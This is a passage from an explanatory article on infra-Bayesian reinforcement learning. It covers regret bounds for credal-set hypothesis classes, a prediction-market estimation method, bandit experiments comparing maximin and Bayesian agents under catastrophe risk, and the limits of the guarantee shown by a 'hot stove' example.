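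- In another family, with a dimension D of at least 4, s can be made about as small as 1/T. Regret is then at least of order T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). For D = 21 this is T^0.9, so no bound proportional to √T can hold for every s.
- In a third family, d is 2 and s is 1, but R can be arbitrarily large. When R is about T^1.5, regret is proportional to T, and the agent learns essentially nothing useful in the time it has.

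Kosoy didn't determine whether k is necessary. As s tends to zero in the second family, the equations turn into inequalities, such as "this average is at least 0.3". Then no single power of T with an exponent below 1 bounds the regret in every dimension. Inequalities are a natural way to express partial knowledge, so this significantly limits what an agent can learn quickly.

### Bounds for general classes

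Appel and Kosoy removed the linear structure by extending the decision-estimation coefficient to credal sets. In their version, a hypothesis is hard to rule out if the agent's current estimate is close to some member of its credal set. The regret is at most

2T × coefficient + a + 2T × delta

where delta is a small failure probability and a limits how much the agent's estimates exaggerate its rewards. The coefficient depends on the class and on a radius √(b/T), where b limits the estimates' total error.

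For N hypotheses, b can be as low as ln(2N/delta). With delta = 0.01, this is 12.2 for a thousand hypotheses and 19.1 for a million. The limit a doesn't depend on N, and is about 470 over 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. A larger class therefore makes estimation only slightly harder, but the coefficient may still be large, as it is when only one lever in a long row gives a reward.

The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's odds lie outside that hypothesis's credal set, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth never changes. The bettor for a true hypothesis starts with 1/(2N) of the wealth and can never hold more than the total, so the odds can't be badly wrong for long. The weights in a Bayesian mixture limit its errors similarly.

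Another bettor profits when the odds overstate the reward. This bettor is needed because an estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose a lever is known to pay at least 0.7 on average and actually pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high in every round.

The method also extends to infinite classes through finite covers. For Kosoy's linear bandits, it replaces the factor d² with d, which matches the best possible dependence for ordinary linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy's lower bound is looser than the one for ordinary environments. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the radius, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). The two bounds still separate classes where regret can grow more slowly than some power of T below 1 from classes where it can't, provided that good estimates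 are possible.

Neither work addresses the agent's computation time. The market needs a bettor for every hypothesis, and the agent must solve a new optimization problem in each round. For Markov decision processes with an adversary, there is a polynomial-time algorithm with regret proportional to √T, but it assumes the agent can see which move the adversary made. Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural here because their adversary stands for whatever the agent can't model.

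### An implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems without states, where each round is a fresh choice. A credal set may have infinitely many members, but the worst case is always found at one of its extreme points, so the program stores only those. The update never creates new extreme points. The designer can combine hypotheses with ordinary weights or leave them unweighted, in which case the agent judges its options by the worst hypothesis.

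When its set had a single member, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian in four ordinary two-armed bandits. It also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this tests how it evaluates policies, not how it learns.

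In another test, caution can make the agent miss rewards. One arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The agent always pulls the second arm because it guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. It would do this even if the first arm had paid more in every round so far, since an adversary might be luring it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also pull the second arm, so the agent's advantage here is only over Bayesians with worse priors.

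In the main experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one that pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and one that pays 1 with a probability of 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying arm occasionally causes a catastrophe, a payoff of −1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a probability of either 99% or 1%.

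| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | greedy Bayesian, weight 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | greedy Bayesian, weight 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, weight 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | greedy Bayesian, weight 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly all the reward it could have gained from the better arm. An agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100 has a regret of 39.6.

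Every Bayesian in the experiment had the risky world in its class, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a hypothesis is missing. The Bayesian with the wrong prior failed because it gave the risky world too little weight. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000 on each pull, the trapped arm's expected reward is 10 lower in a risky world, so a weight above 4% is enough to make a Bayesian avoid it once it knows which arm gives a reward more often. A Bayesian that starts at 1% has almost no evidence of danger until the first catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed rate. The result shows that a maximin agent is safer than a Bayesian with a bad prior, provided that the maximin agent's designer has thought of the danger. To test the main argument for infra-Bayesianism, the experiment would need a world that neither agent can fully describe.

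Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only finitely many outcomes and small classes, and that continuous states, large classes and learned approximations remain open problems. They leave planning over several steps to future work. They note that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### The hot stove

The regret guarantee does not ensure that an agent can learn a simple fact about its world without understanding everything else, although this was the original hope. For instance, it does not ensure that the agent will learn that a hot stove always burns its hand and then stop touching the stove.

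Suppose the agent knows about the stove but has no model of the weather or of the coins it sometimes finds. Its hypotheses allow everything it doesn't model to go as badly as possible. If the weather is bad and it finds no coins, a burn would bring its reward below the guaranteed level, so it must avoid the stove to have low regret. But if the sun comes out and it finds a coin, its reward may be high enough to stay above that level even after a burn. Its regret is then low whether or not it touches the stove. The same thing happened with the learner on the square-free pattern when its hypotheses explained too few of the 0s.

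One defence is that the agent touches the stove to explore. In a rich enough class, there is always some hypothesis under which touching it does some good, and people who played with chemicals must once have looked just as foolish. A natural algorithm with low regret, such as one that follows the most promising plausible hypothesis, would touch the stove only for such a reason. This is a fair defence of the algorithms, but it doesn't fix the guarantee. The agent in the example has already burned its hand many times, and it is odd that good weather should remove the only proven reason for it to stop.

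A stricter standard might help, such as requiring the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when small random errors disturb the environment. But two hypotheses can both be true and have different optimal policies, so the agent can't always meet this standard for both.

Another idea is to add hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be, such as "events unrelated to the stove cause an average loss of at most c per step". It is hard to choose the averaging period. If it is 100 steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate every such hypothesis that is strict enough to be useful. If it is the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis has to depend on gamma, and the class may no longer be learnable. One hypothesis that depends on gamma is that the stove burns for half of the agent's lifetime and then turns things to gold. The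 agent can test this only by burning its hand for half its life, however patient it is. If the number of burns were fixed at 10,000, a patient enough agent could test it with little loss.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a prior and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value on average over that prior, but this form of Bayes-optimality doesn't solve the problem either. With a strange enough prior, false Morse code messages can still deceive the agent. If the only hypotheses that explain the messages are ones in which obedience is rewarded, the agent will obey, because an unrestricted adversary would have had no reason to send messages instead of making things worse. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, but it might equally protect an ordinary Bayesian.

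The proved guarantees are still weak for an agent in an arbitrary environment, although they cover some cases that ordinary regret bounds miss. To be useful, a hypothesis class must explain most of the good things that happen to the agent and still be small enough to compute with. Supporters expect such classes to exist, partly because fairly simple learning algorithms, such as those used in deep learning, already work across many domains. Sceptics doubt that theorists can specify precisely which environments a realistic class would have to cover.
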